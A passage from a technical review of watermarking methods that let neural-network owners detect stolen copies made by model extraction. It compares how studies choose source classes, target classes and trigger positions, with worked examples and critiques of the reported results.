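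Soft labels probably explain why the watermark survives extraction. The probabilities that the marked model gives to the less likely classes contain information about its decision boundaries, and a copy that reproduces them may also reproduce the unusual region around the blends. Lv and colleagues report that their watermark does not survive extraction with hard labels, which they attribute to hard labels containing less information about the boundaries.

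### Which two classes?

Lv and colleagues picked their source and target classes at random. They also tested other choices on CIFAR-10, again at random:

| Source classes | Target class | Watermark success in copy |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, automobile | Bird | 76.20% |
| Cat, deer | Dog | 76.80% |
| Frog, horse | Ship | 75.90% |
| Truck, airplane | Automobile | 75.70% |

They concluded that the choice of source classes has little effect. The rates differ by at most 1.1 points, and with 1,000 test images each rate has a standard error of about 1.35 points from sampling alone. But ten classes allow 45 pairs with eight possible targets each, so the test covered 4 of 360 combinations. The results make large differences between typical choices unlikely, but a few choices could still be bad.

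Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, also use two source classes, mainly to make a watermark resist fine-tuning and pruning. In one version, they put two whole images at opposite corners of a canvas twice as wide and high, and leave the other corners white. In the other, they merge the pixels of the two images as $r x_1 + (1-r) x_2$. Values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for $r$ all gave 100% watermark success in the marked model.

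Wen and colleagues also switch off randomly chosen weights at each training step so that the watermark does not depend on a few neurons. This masking raised watermark success after fine-tuning by about 10 points on average, so the method's resistance is not due to the source classes alone. They did not test the method against extraction.

One experiment tested whether adding a second watermark with different classes would erase the first. On CIFAR-10, one watermark used airplanes and cats as source classes and automobile as the target, and the other used birds and deer as source classes and dog as the target. The original watermark still worked on every test image after the second was added. It also survived when both watermarks used the same source and target classes, which is less surprising because the second then reinforces the first.

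### Blends without extra training

Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, look for blends that a finished model already misclassifies. They take two images $x_1$ and $x_2$ from different classes, using data kept out of training, and compute

$$x^* = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. They keep the blend only if the model assigns it to a third class, different from the classes of both images, and this prediction becomes its label. For example, if the model classifies a blend of 60% cat and 40% truck as a frog, the blend is a candidate for the trigger set with the label "frog". The owner does not have to choose a pair of source classes, because each blend uses a new random pair.

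The owner then has to find mistakes that a copy is likely to repeat. Pautov and colleagues add random noise to the model's weights to make 64 variants, called proxy models, and keep a blend only if every variant gives it the same label as the original model does. Agreement among all 64 gives 95% confidence that another variant made the same way would agree with a probability of at least 90%.

This guarantee does not cover real copies. On CIFAR-10, the weights of extracted copies were farther from the original than the limit for the proxy models. The copies still matched 85.10% of the labels after soft-label extraction and 73.70% after hard-label extraction.

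This watermark consists of the model's normal behaviour between classes, so ordinary queries reveal more about it than about a planted watermark, and it is also less distinctive. Independent models trained on all of CIFAR-10 matched 53% to 58% of the labels, presumably because networks that learn the same task make many of the same mistakes.

If the false-positive rate is 58% and hits on different images are independent, the owner needs about 70 hits in 100 to keep the risk of a false accusation near 1%. Hard-label copies average only about 74 hits. Pautov and colleagues suggest also requiring unmarked models to predict a different label, which should lower the false-positive rate.

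### A mosaic of four classes

Yang and colleagues' method, DeepTracer, combines images from four source classes. They argue that four well-chosen classes cover more of the task's feature space, meaning the range of representations that its images produce. They expect a thief who copies the task to copy such a watermark too.

To choose the classes, the owner first trains an unmarked model and records its representation of each training image, called a feature vector. For a class $j$ with $N_j$ feature vectors $f_i^j$, the class centre is

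$$c_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N_j} f_i^j.$$

The owner then sorts the class centres into four clusters with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means starts with four provisional cluster centres and assigns each class to the nearest one. It then moves each cluster centre to the average of its classes, and repeats both steps until no class changes cluster. The aim is to make the total squared distance between classes and their cluster centres small:

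$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_{c_j \in C_k}\|c_j - m_k\|^2,$$

where $m_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$. From each cluster, the owner takes the class whose centre is nearest to $m_k$.

For a smaller example, suppose six class centres lie on a plane: cat at (1, 1), dog at (2, 1), horse at (3, 4), car at (8, 1), truck at (9, 2) and ship at (10, 6). The owner wants two clusters and uses the positions of cat and horse as the initial cluster centres. Dog is nearer to cat, while car, truck and ship are nearer to horse. The averages of these two groups are (1.5, 1) and (7.5, 3.25).

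Horse is now 3.4 units from the first cluster centre and 4.6 from the second, so it moves to the first cluster. The new centres are (2, 2) and (9, 3), and no class changes cluster after that. In the first cluster, dog is 1 unit from the centre, cat 1.4 and horse 2.2. In the second, truck is 1 unit away, car 2.2 and ship 3.2. The owner therefore chooses dog and truck.

This rule picks a typical class from each cluster, which does not necessarily cover as much space as possible. In the example, cat and ship are 10.3 units apart, but dog and truck are only 7.1 apart. The rule also leaves a tie whenever a cluster contains exactly two classes, because both are equally far from their average. That could easily happen with ten classes and four clusters.

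On CIFAR-10, the rule selected airplane, cat, horse and truck. When Yang and colleagues applied it to a stolen model with the CIFAR-10 training data, it selected airplane, automobile, cat and frog. They regard this difference as an advantage because a thief cannot easily work out the source classes. But the selected classes may therefore be typical only of one model's representations and not of the task in general.

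To make a trigger input, the owner takes an image from each source class, halves its width and height, and arranges the four images in a two-by-two grid. The mosaic is the same size as an ordinary image and shows all four source images in full, whereas cropping and striping cut parts away. The owner labels the mosaics with the class that the unmarked model finds least likely for them. A thief's ordinary queries will usually include the source classes separately, so the copy can learn the parts of a mosaic from them but not the secret label for the combination.

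### Training on mosaics and filtering them

DeepTracer's training loss includes the usual classification losses for ordinary images and mosaics. It also includes a same-class coupling loss with two terms. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between the last layer's output for input $i$ and the centre of class $j$, and let $y_i$ be the input's assigned label. For $N$ inputs, the two terms are

$$L_{intra} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d_{i y_i}^{\,2}, \qquad L_{inter} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq y_i}\max\big(0,\; m - d_{ij}\big)^2.$$

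The first term pulls each input towards the centre of its assigned class, which for the mosaics is the target class. The second pushes each input away from any other class's centre that is closer than the margin $m$. With a margin of 5, an input 3 units from another class's centre adds $2^2 = 4$ to the sum, and an input 6 units away adds nothing. Yang and colleagues give the first term a weight of 0.01 and the second a weight of 3.

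In a copy of a CIFAR-10 model, watermark success was 82.30% without the coupling loss and 94.61% with it. Using only the first term of the loss gave 89.62%, and using only the second gave 84.35%. The 84.35% figure may be unreliable, because the other results reported for that model are identical to those for the model with neither term.

The combination loss in Lv and colleagues' MEA-Defender keeps the outputs for blends close to those for the source classes. Yang and colleagues' coupling loss does nearly the opposite, pushing the mosaics away from every class except the target. Both losses helped the watermark survive extraction, so keeping the outputs close to those for the source classes is not essential.

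After training, the owner filters the mosaics in two stages. The owner first extracts a trial copy and keeps only the mosaics that both the marked model and the trial copy give the target label and an unmarked model does not. The owner then selects the 2,000 remaining mosaics to which the trial copy gives the target label with the highest probability. Success in a separate stolen model rose from 94.61% to 95.86% after the first stage and to 98.75% after the second.

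The filter changes only the test images, not the watermark in the model, so the source classes do not explain this gain of about 4 points. Yang and colleagues found that the same filter also improved the results of three other methods. The unmarked model's rate fell from 0.07% to zero, but this drop is guaranteed if the owner measures the rate on the same unmarked model that the filter uses.

### Does wider coverage help?

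Yang and colleagues illustrate the case for wider coverage with overlapping ellipses, in which four well-spread classes cover more of the feature space than four neighbouring ones. The ellipses are only a drawing. The nearest measurement is a test in their appendix of different numbers of source classes, using CIFAR-10 and soft labels but no filter:

| Source classes per mosaic | Success in unmarked model | Success in stolen model |
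|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40% | 92.12% |
| 4 | 0.07% | 94.61% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 93.75% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 81.84% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that four source classes work best. But four beats two by only 2.5 points, and differences between training runs could be that large. Eight classes do clearly worse, but adding classes also shrinks the images. With eight, each image gets an eighth of the area and loses its original proportions. The test therefore cannot separate any benefit of wider coverage from the harm of shrinking the images.

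Their comparison of combination methods has a similar problem. The mosaic survived better than two-class combinations and combinations of partial images, but it differs from them in several ways. Choosing the source classes by their rule also gave better results than choosing at random, but that test changed the target class too.

Plots of the models' representations show that, in an unmarked model, the mosaics lie between their four source classes. After watermarking, the mosaics' representations become more similar to those of ordinary images from the various task classes. The plots show the effect of training with only one set of source classes, so they can't establish whether another set would have worked less well.

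The choice of query images provides a more direct test. If the watermark survives because the queries cover the features of its source classes, then CIFAR-10 queries should preserve it best, since they contain those very classes. Yang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both tested this on CIFAR-10 models with Knockoff, an extraction method that selects queries from a large pool of images:

| Query images | DeepTracer success in copy | MEA-Defender success in copy |
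|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.45% | 97.93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.65% | 95.85% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 99.85% | 97.99% |
| NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) | 99.75% | Not tested |
| Caltech-256 (photographs of objects) | Not tested | 65.44% |
| Fashion MNIST | 51.35% | Not tested |

DeepTracer's watermark survived less well with CIFAR-10 queries than with any of the other photographs. Yang and colleagues suggest that more varied images make the features of a mosaic easier to learn. If so, the watermark's survival depends partly on how varied the thief's queries are, which the owner cannot control. MEA-Defender's results are nearly equal across the first three datasets.

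Yang and colleagues also simulated a thief who avoids the source classes. The thief copied a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using queries from only some of its 1,000 classes. The copy's watermark success was 27.60% with queries from 10 classes and 89.65% with queries from 500. The watermark can therefore survive without queries from its source classes. The features of those classes may still matter, because ImageNet has many similar classes, such as dog breeds, and images from those could have supplied the same features.

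A proper test would compare widely spread and closely grouped source classes while keeping the target class, the number of images and their size the same. Yang and colleagues do not report such a test. Lv and colleagues tested four pairs, but each consists of two animals or two vehicles, so none is widely spread, as cat and truck would be. For now, an owner has better evidence for keeping the source images large enough to recognise than for spreading the source classes widely.

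## Choosing the target class

After choosing the source images, the owner has to decide which wrong class the model should learn to predict for them. Unmarked models should almost never predict this target class, which is a reason to pick one that looks nothing like the trigger inputs. But the watermark may be easier to learn, and more likely to survive in a copy, if the target class resembles them.

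### Answers that unmarked models would also give

Jia and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with handwritten digits. Suppose the source class is 1, the target class is 7, and the trigger is a horizontal line near the top of the image. The line makes the 1 look like a 7, so even an unmarked model classifies the image as a 7, and the owner learns nothing from the test. Training on such images can also reduce the marked model's accuracy.

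The same trigger would cause no such problem if the target class were 4. An unmarked model would still output 7, so an output of 4 would be good evidence of copying. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the finished trigger inputs, so an owner who compares only the plain source images with the target class can miss the problem.

Jia and colleagues ask for a target class that is "semantically different" from the trigger inputs, meaning an unmarked model is unlikely to confuse the two. A person can judge this by eye for digits, but it is harder for mosaics of four photographs or when there are a hundred classes.

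### The least likely class

Yang and colleagues replace that judgement with a calculation. The owner trains an unmarked model, runs all $n$ trigger inputs through it and records $p_i^j$, the probability that it gives to class $j$ for input $i$. The owner then averages the probabilities for each class and picks the class with the lowest average:

$$P^j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^j, \qquad y^w = \arg\min_j P^j.$$

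Here $y^w$ is the target class. For example, suppose a model has four classes and the owner has made three trigger inputs from airplanes and cats:

| Trigger input | Airplane | Cat | Frog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The owner chooses frog as the target class. Ship would be riskier, because the unmarked model nearly classified the third input as a ship and another unmarked model might well classify it as one. The real CIFAR-10 experiment also used frog as the target class, with mosaics of airplanes, cats, horses and trucks.

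The rule takes little compute because it needs only one unmarked model and no extra training for each candidate class. But it minimises a class's average probability, while the false-positive rate measures how often the model predicts that class. Suppose that, for 20 trigger inputs, the model gives deer a probability of 0.90 once and zero otherwise, and gives frog 0.05 every time. The rule selects deer because its average is lower, at 0.045, even though deer has a false-positive rate of 5% and frog's is zero. An owner can avoid this by also counting how often the model predicts each class.

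### Measured false-positive rates

Yang and colleagues measured how often unmarked models gave the labels assigned by ten kinds of watermark. The table shows nine of the ten kinds. Random guessing would match the assigned label about 10% of the time on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% of the time on CIFAR-100.

| Trigger inputs | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small block of pixels in a corner | 10.47% | 9.40% | 1.30% |
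| Text such as "TEST" | 7.66% | 6.39% | 1.16% |
| Noise pattern | 8.89% | 9.48% | 1.10% |
| Images from outside the task, one label | 1.10% | 18.56% | 1.08% |
| Abstract images, different labels | 12.62% | 9.66% | 0.00% |
| Task images with random labels | 4.00% | 10.24% | 0.00% |
| EWE | 0.07% | 0.91% | 0.00% |
| MEA-Defender (blends of two classes) | 0.65% | 2.01% | 1.75% |
| DeepTracer (mosaics of four classes) | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

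The rates for the corner block, the text and the noise are close to chance, probably because the trigger images come from every class. An unmarked model gives most of these images their true label despite the trigger. On a ten-class task, about a tenth of them belong to the target class, and these count as hits. An owner can prevent this by leaving images of the target class out of the trigger set.

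Unmarked models rarely give MEA-Defender's target label, even though Lv and colleagues chose its classes at random. An unmarked model usually classifies a blend of an airplane and an automobile as one or the other, so any third label is rare. Choosing the least likely class as the target could lower this rate by at most about two percentage points. DeepTracer's rates of zero are partly due to its filter, although its CIFAR-10 rate was already close to zero without the filter.

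A rule for choosing the target class would have helped most with the outside images on CIFAR-10. Their rate of 18.56% is nearly twice what guessing would give, so the unmarked model evidently already tended to assign them to the target class. The remaining 81.44% of the answers were spread over nine classes, so at least one of those classes must have had a rate of 9.05% or less.

The false-positive rate of a watermarking method can vary widely between studies. For EWE on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues measured 17.53%, Yang and colleagues 0.91% and Mei and colleagues 0.00%. Different source images, triggers or target classes could explain the gap. If a suspect model gave the target label to 25% of the trigger inputs, that would be strong evidence of theft with a false-positive rate of 0.00%, but weak evidence with a rate of 17.53%.

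The rate also depends on how the innocent model was trained. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 watermark on models that other people might plausibly have trained:

| Model without the owner's watermark | Share given the target label |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 training | 0.06% |
| Similar photographs from another dataset | 0.87% |
| MixUp (averages pairs of training images) | 0.31% |
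| CutMix (pastes part of one training image into another) | 4.50% |
| MEA-Defender watermark | 5.93% |
| DeepTracer watermark, same source classes, different target | 3.29% |
| DeepTracer watermark, different source classes and target | 7.64% |

The highest rates come from models whose training included images cut and pasted together. Such a model treats mosaics differently from the ordinary unmarked model that the owner used to choose the target class, so the two may have different least likely classes. All the rates are still well below the 20% that Yang and colleagues require to call a model stolen. An owner who expects competitors to use CutMix, a common training technique of this kind, could include a model trained with it when averaging the probabilities.

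Yang and colleagues also calculate that, with ten classes and 2,000 test images, an unmarked model would almost never reach this threshold, but they assume its predictions are independent and random. Unmarked models' predictions are not random, which is the only reason the least-likely-class rule is useful, so the measured rates are better evidence.

### The case for a similar target class

EWE trains the model to represent the trigger inputs like ordinary images of the target class. Jia and colleagues expected this to be easier when the source and target classes have a similar structure, and they used the class centres to estimate the similarity. For this purpose a class centre is the average of the class's raw data, so the owner can compute it without training a model. For two centres $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

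$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Suppose each image has only four pixels, and the source class has its centre at $(0.8, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$. A candidate target class with its centre at $(0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3)$ is bright in the same places, and its similarity to the source class is 0.96. A second candidate, with its centre at $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.8)$, is bright where the source class is dark, and its similarity is 0.25. The owner would choose the first candidate.

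To test this, Jia and colleagues trained a marked model and extracted a copy for each of 90 class pairs on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and Speech Commands, keeping all other settings the same. The copies were always highly accurate, but some pairs left much less of the watermark in the copy than others.

On Fashion MNIST, watermark success in the copy was generally higher when the source and target classes were more similar, with no loss of accuracy. The source images were MNIST digits, so the similarity was between a digit and a type of clothing. Jia and colleagues subtract the unmarked model's rate from the success rates they report. This corrects for unmarked models giving the target label to digits that resemble it, so the copies must have learned something from the marked model.

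There was no clear trend on Speech Commands, where the source and target classes were both spoken words from the task. Jia and colleagues suggest that the words differ too little for the similarity to be useful. Random variation may also have hidden an effect. In their main experiments, watermark success in the copies was 41.65% on Speech Commands, with a reported spread of ±22 points, compared with 58.10% and ±13 points for the smaller network on Fashion MNIST. With that much variation, detecting a moderate trend would take several runs for each pair of classes.

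A similar target class increases the risk of false positives, but the pixel adjustment in EWE can reduce it. The owner changes the input $X$ in the direction that increases a clean model's loss for predicting the target class:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X \mathcal{L}_{CE}(X, c_T)\big).$$

Here $c_T$ is the target class and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the step. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, a pixel with a value of 0.40 and a positive gradient changes to 0.50. Jia and colleagues use one large step at a time because its effect carries over to other models better than the effect of many small steps. The owner needs an effect on every unmarked model, including those not yet trained.

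An owner could therefore pick a target class with a similar overall structure and remove the details that an unmarked model might mistake for the target class. Jia and colleagues used this adjustment in their main experiments but did not compare similar and dissimilar class pairs with and without it.

### All the class pairs of CIFAR-10

In a June 2026 paper, Mei and colleagues tested every combination of source and target class on CIFAR-10. Their training method, T2S, simulates model extraction and adjusts the model so that the watermark survives it. Copies extracted with soft labels gave the target label to 99.27% of the trigger inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.51 points across the class pairs. The lowest result was 78%, with cat as the source class and dog as the target.

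The cat and dog pair accounts for most of the variation. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, and without this one the average rises to about 99.5% and the standard deviation falls to about 1.1 points. For nearly every pair, the choice of classes made no practical difference to whether the watermark survived. Even 78% would be ample evidence against a model if unmarked models rarely give the target label.

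The choice may matter more for accuracy. The unmarked model had an accuracy of 90.05%. With truck and frog, the pair used in the main experiments, the marked model had 89.54%, about 0.5 points lower. Across all the pairs, the marked models averaged 88.34%, about 1.7 points lower than the unmarked model. An owner who picks a pair at random should therefore expect to lose more accuracy than in the main experiments.

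Cats and dogs look alike, so the similarity heuristic of Jia and colleagues would favour the pair that did worst here. The source images could explain the disagreement. A thief copying a clothing classifier has no reason to send it digits, so its answers don't contradict a link between a digit and a type of clothing. But a thief copying a CIFAR-10 model sends it many ordinary images of cats and dogs, and the answers train the copy to distinguish them. This training may interfere more with the watermark when the classes are more alike. The Speech Commands result fits this explanation, since its source classes also came from the task and similarity did not help.

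The trigger may also have contributed. Mei and colleagues use a pattern that covers the whole image and is optimised to make the source class easier for an unmarked model to recognise. An unmarked model is then more likely to classify a cat with this pattern as a cat, which helps keep the false-positive rate low. For truck and frog, an unmarked model gave the target label to only 0.32% of the trigger inputs. But the marked model has to classify the cats that are easiest to recognise as dogs, and the copy has to learn the same exception.

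### Trigger or training?

The training method, more than the pattern itself, explains most of the high survival across pairs. With truck and frog, the watermark nearly disappeared from the copy when Mei and colleagues left out the rehearsal, but survived almost completely when they included it. On CIFAR-100, with apple as the source class and willow tree as the target, the rehearsal raised success from 28.87% to 97.40%. On the same dataset, it raised success from 52.67% to about 95% for outside images and from 21.53% to about 95% for two-class blends.

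The rehearsal may also explain why the differences between pairs are small, but this is less certain. When nearly every pair reaches 100%, the experiment cannot show whether some pairs are naturally easier to copy. Settling the question would require testing all 90 pairs without the rehearsal. If the results then varied widely, a careful choice of classes would be necessary only with a weaker training method.

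Such a test would need many runs per class pair. Without the rehearsal, the CIFAR-100 result with the learned pattern had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs that all used the same class pair. With only one run per pair, one target class could easily look better than another by chance.

The target class also made little difference in the four combinations that Lv and colleagues tested. The success rate in their copies was about 76%, so a better choice of class could have raised the rate noticeably.

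### The joint test in DeepTracer

Compared with random choice, Yang and colleagues' rules for choosing classes raised watermark success in the stolen model by 9.35 percentage points. They also lowered the false-positive rate, the share of trigger inputs to which the unmarked model gave the target label, by 4.39 points. Random choice must therefore have produced a false-positive rate of at least 4.39%, since a rate cannot be negative.

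The test changed the source classes and the target class together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The lower false-positive rate probably comes mainly from the target class, since the rule selects a class to which unmarked models give a low probability. But the source classes could have helped too, because a mosaic of four classes that the model recognises easily leaves less probability for every other class, including the target.

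It is harder to tell why the watermark survived better. The least likely class should usually be quite unlike the mosaics, so choosing it should have made survival less likely if a similar target class were important. Perhaps the better source classes more than made up for a worse target, or perhaps similarity matters little in DeepTracer because one of its loss terms already pulls the mosaics towards the target class.

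Two more versions of the experiment would separate these explanations, one combining the selected source classes with a random target class and the other combining random source classes with the least likely target class. The least-likely-class rule is well justified as a way to avoid false positives, but there is no direct evidence yet that it helps a watermark survive.

### One target class or several?

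An owner can also give different trigger inputs different labels, as Adi and colleagues did with their abstract images, so that no single class looks suspicious. The model then has to memorise each image's label instead of learning one general rule.

Yang and colleagues tested both approaches with images from outside the task. One watermark used abstract art with different labels, and the other used unrelated images that all had the same label. They extracted copies with three methods: Knockoff; JBDA, which alters a few training images to make more queries; and DFME, which generates artificial images. The table gives watermark success after soft-label extraction.

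| Model tested | Fashion MNIST, different labels | Fashion MNIST, one label | CIFAR-10, different labels | CIFAR-10, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 12.62% | 1.10% | 9.66% | 18.56% |
| Copy by JBDA | 19.04% | 96.17% | 10.26% | 31.80% |
| Copy by Knockoff | 39.98% | 26.54% | 43.78% | 56.89% |
| Copy by DFME | 17.16% | 94.31% | 18.64% | 53.16% |

The watermark with one label has the higher success rate in five of the six comparisons, but a fair comparison must also account for false-positive rates. For CIFAR-10 copies made with Knockoff, the success rate exceeded the unmarked model's rate by 34 points with different labels and by a similar 38 points with one label. On Fashion MNIST, the Knockoff margins were 27 and 25 points, respectively.

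One label clearly outperformed different labels in the Fashion MNIST copies made by the other two methods, with success above 94% compared with less than 20%. The DFME result on CIFAR-10 is less convincing because that copy had an accuracy of only 17.12% on the main task, and a model that poor may assign the same class to a large share of all images. If that is the target class, the watermark will seem to have survived even though the copy has learned very little.

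With hard labels, the one-label watermark survived better in the Knockoff copies on CIFAR-10, where its success rate was 29 points above the unmarked rate, compared with 16 points for the other watermark. Neither watermark survived well on CIFAR-100, where success was below 7% in every copy.

These results favour a single label, but the two watermarks also used different images. Abstract art may be harder to learn from ordinary queries than the unrelated images. A fair comparison would test the same images with a single label and with random labels.

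Jia and colleagues suggest marking several source classes and entangling them with several target classes, which is a compromise between using one label and giving every image a random label. They tested only one class pair at a time. If 3s with a square became 5s and 8s with a square became 1s, the model could still learn general rules, and a model that was not copied would have to make two different unusual mistakes to look like a copy.

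### A class that the task does not have

The Class-Feature Watermark of Xiao and colleagues gives one label to images from several outside classes. It is named for how the model learns to treat these images as a single new class. For CIFAR-10, the trigger set had 150 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes not found in CIFAR-10. For DBPedia, a collection of short texts on 14 kinds of subject, a language model wrote 300 passages in DBPedia's style but on other subjects. For Speech Commands, the owner used 300 recordings from four classes of words outside the task.

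Yang and colleagues' least-likely-class rule reduces false positives by choosing a target class that unmarked models rarely assign to the trigger inputs. Xiao and colleagues instead choose inputs so varied that an unmarked model should scatter them over many classes, which keeps the false-positive rate low for any target class. The owner can check this by running the inputs through an unmarked model and leave out any that gather in one class.

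The images should not be too strange, however. Xiao and colleagues warn that false positives can become common when the images are very far from the main task. They score how close the trigger set is to the task's data, with a maximum of 1, and claim ownership only if the score is above 0.98.

The owner gives the images one of the task's existing labels, so the new class exists only in the way the model groups them. The model does not get an eleventh output, which anyone who saw its soft labels would notice. The false-positive rates are above zero, which confirms this, because an unmarked model with ten outputs could never give an eleventh label.

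### Planning for a second label

Xiao and colleagues designed this watermark to withstand their removal attack, which disturbs the decision boundaries around ordinary images. When they applied the attack to a CIFAR-10 model with 250 outside images as the trigger set, the share of those images that received the target label fell from 100% to 19.60%. But the model still gave the images similar representations, so it tended to assign them together to another class.

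The owner can use this by counting two labels as hits, the target class and the class that the trigger images move to. Xiao and colleagues call the second class the deformation label and try to predict it from the model's activations. For each class, they find the principal direction, along which the representations of its ordinary images vary most. They expect the trigger images to move to the class whose principal direction is most nearly opposite the target class's.

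Suppose the target class has direction $(1, 0)$, and three other classes have directions $(0.1, 0.99)$, $(-0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.2, 0.98)$. Their cosine similarities to the target class are about 0.1, $-0.8$ and $-0.2$, so the owner would expect the images to move to the second of these classes, whose similarity is $-0.8$. If two classes had similarities near $-0.8$, the images might split between them. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend a target class with only one likely deformation label.

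In their tests, the classes that received the images did have negative similarities to the target class, while the other classes were closer to perpendicular. This method uses activations more specifically than comparing class centres does, but a principal direction can point either way along its line. The owner therefore needs a fixed rule for choosing the sign, or the prediction could change from one calculation to the next.

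The next table shows the share of trigger inputs that received either of the two labels. The ranges cover two extraction methods. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into 20 larger ones, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Unmarked model | Copy | Copy after the removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00% | 88.00–94.00% | 74.67–79.33% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.67% | 81.33–85.33% | 64.67–70.67% |
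| Imagenette | 11.35% | 83.33–86.67% | 73.33–76.67% |
| DBPedia | 15.39% | 94.32–97.33% | 80.64–88.72% |
| Speech Commands | 8.66% | 94.00–95.00% | 79.35–82.12% |

The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% after extraction and removal, but the lowest result in the table is 64.67%, still nearly ten times the unmarked model's rate. The watermark reduced accuracy by less than 0.4 points on four of the datasets and by 2.7 points on Imagenette. Xiao and colleagues think entanglement reduced accuracy more on Imagenette because its images are more detailed.

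Counting two labels also makes accidental hits more likely. With ten classes, random guessing would produce one of the two labels 20% of the time. The unmarked models stayed below the guessing rate on every dataset except DBPedia, where they were about one percentage point above it. The owner has to name both labels before testing the suspect model. If the owner chose the second label afterwards, an unmarked model that put 40% of the images into any one class would score at least 40%.

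The second label adds little before a removal attack. The CIFAR-10 copies gave the target label to 91.33% of the trigger inputs and one of the two labels to 94.00%. The second label also doesn't explain all of the resistance to removal. After Xiao and colleagues attacked the marked models directly, without extracting copies first, the models still gave the target label to more than 92% of the trigger inputs on all five datasets.

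The same attack reduced EWE and MEA-Defender to less than 6% in copies of CIFAR-10 models. This large difference cannot be credited to the target class alone, because the Class-Feature Watermark also uses outside images and its own loss terms. Testing a version with the same images and loss terms but several target labels would show how much the single made-up class contributes.

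## Choosing where the trigger goes

An owner who has decided that 3s with a white square should be classified as 5s still has 676 places to put the square. A square in a corner leaves the digit intact, so an unmarked model should still classify the image as a 3. Putting it over the strokes changes features that the main task depends on, which might tie the watermark more closely to that task. Methods choose the position using gradients, trial and error, the owner's digital signature or random selection.

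### EWE's gradient map

EWE uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which rises as the watermark inputs mix with ordinary inputs of the target class. In the algorithm of Jia and colleagues, the owner starts with source images $X_w$ that have no trigger yet and ordinary target-class images $X_{c_T}$. The owner then computes how fast the loss would rise as each pixel of the source images gets brighter:

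$$G = \nabla_{X_w}\,\mathrm{SNNL}\big([X_w, X_{c_T}],\, Y',\, T\big).$$

For each source image, $G$ is a map with one gradient per pixel. The owner slides the trigger over the map, multiplies each trigger value by the gradient underneath it, and adds the products. If the trigger has values $t_{ij}$ and its top left pixel is at row $u$ and column $v$, its score is

$$S(u, v) = \sum_{i,j} t_{ij}\, G_{u+i,\,v+j}.$$

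The trigger goes where the score is highest. For example, suppose that an image has 4 by 4 pixels, the trigger is a 2-by-2 square of ones, and the gradients are

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each score is the sum of the four gradients under the square. In the top left corner this is $0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.4$. The square fits in nine places, with the scores

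$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.9 & 0.7 \\ 0.9 & 1.4 & 0.7 \\ 0.7 & 0.8 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The owner puts the square in the centre, where the score is $0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4$.

This rule needs very little computation, because one gradient map gives the scores of all 676 positions in a digit image. But the scores only roughly predict how much the square will raise the loss, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and painting a black pixel white is the largest change possible.

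The score also does not depend on what is already in the image. Suppose the four central pixels have a brightness of 0.8 and all the others are black. Painting the centre white raises those four pixels by only 0.2 each, so the estimated gain is $0.2 \times 1.4 = 0.28$. In the top right corner, the square would cover three black pixels and one bright one, for a gain of $0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.38$. The corner is the best position, although its score is half that of the centre. Real digits are also bright in the middle, so this could easily happen on MNIST.

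The signs of the gradients also matter. A negative gradient means brightening the pixel would reduce the loss, so a white trigger should not cover that pixel. If the 0.5 in the example were $-0.5$, the centre would score 0.4, and the best position would be one row higher, with a score of 0.9. An owner who used the absolute values would still choose the centre.

The formula does not specify which model supplies the gradient. If the owner computes the loss on raw pixels, the map depends only on the images. If the owner uses a hidden layer's representations, the map also depends on the weights, so a half-trained model might give a different position from a finished one. Each source image has its own map, so to use the same position for all of them, the owner has to combine the maps, for instance by averaging.

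### Changing the other pixels

After placing the trigger, the owner can make EWE's optional adjustments to the rest of the image. In the steps that raise the entanglement loss, the image $X$ becomes

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X\,\mathrm{SNNL}([X, X_{c_T}],\, Y',\, T)\big).$$

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount $\varepsilon$, however small its gradient. In the original example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, eleven of the sixteen pixels get brighter by 0.1. The gradients add up to 2.3, so one step raises the loss by about 0.23. Painting the central square on a black background would raise it by about 1.4, about six times as much.

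On a real digit image, a 3-by-3 square covers 9 of the 784 pixels, and the steps can change the other 775. A few steps could therefore affect entanglement more than moving the square would. These steps also partly oppose the ones that guard against false positives, which make the image look less like the target class to a clean model.

### Does the rule help?

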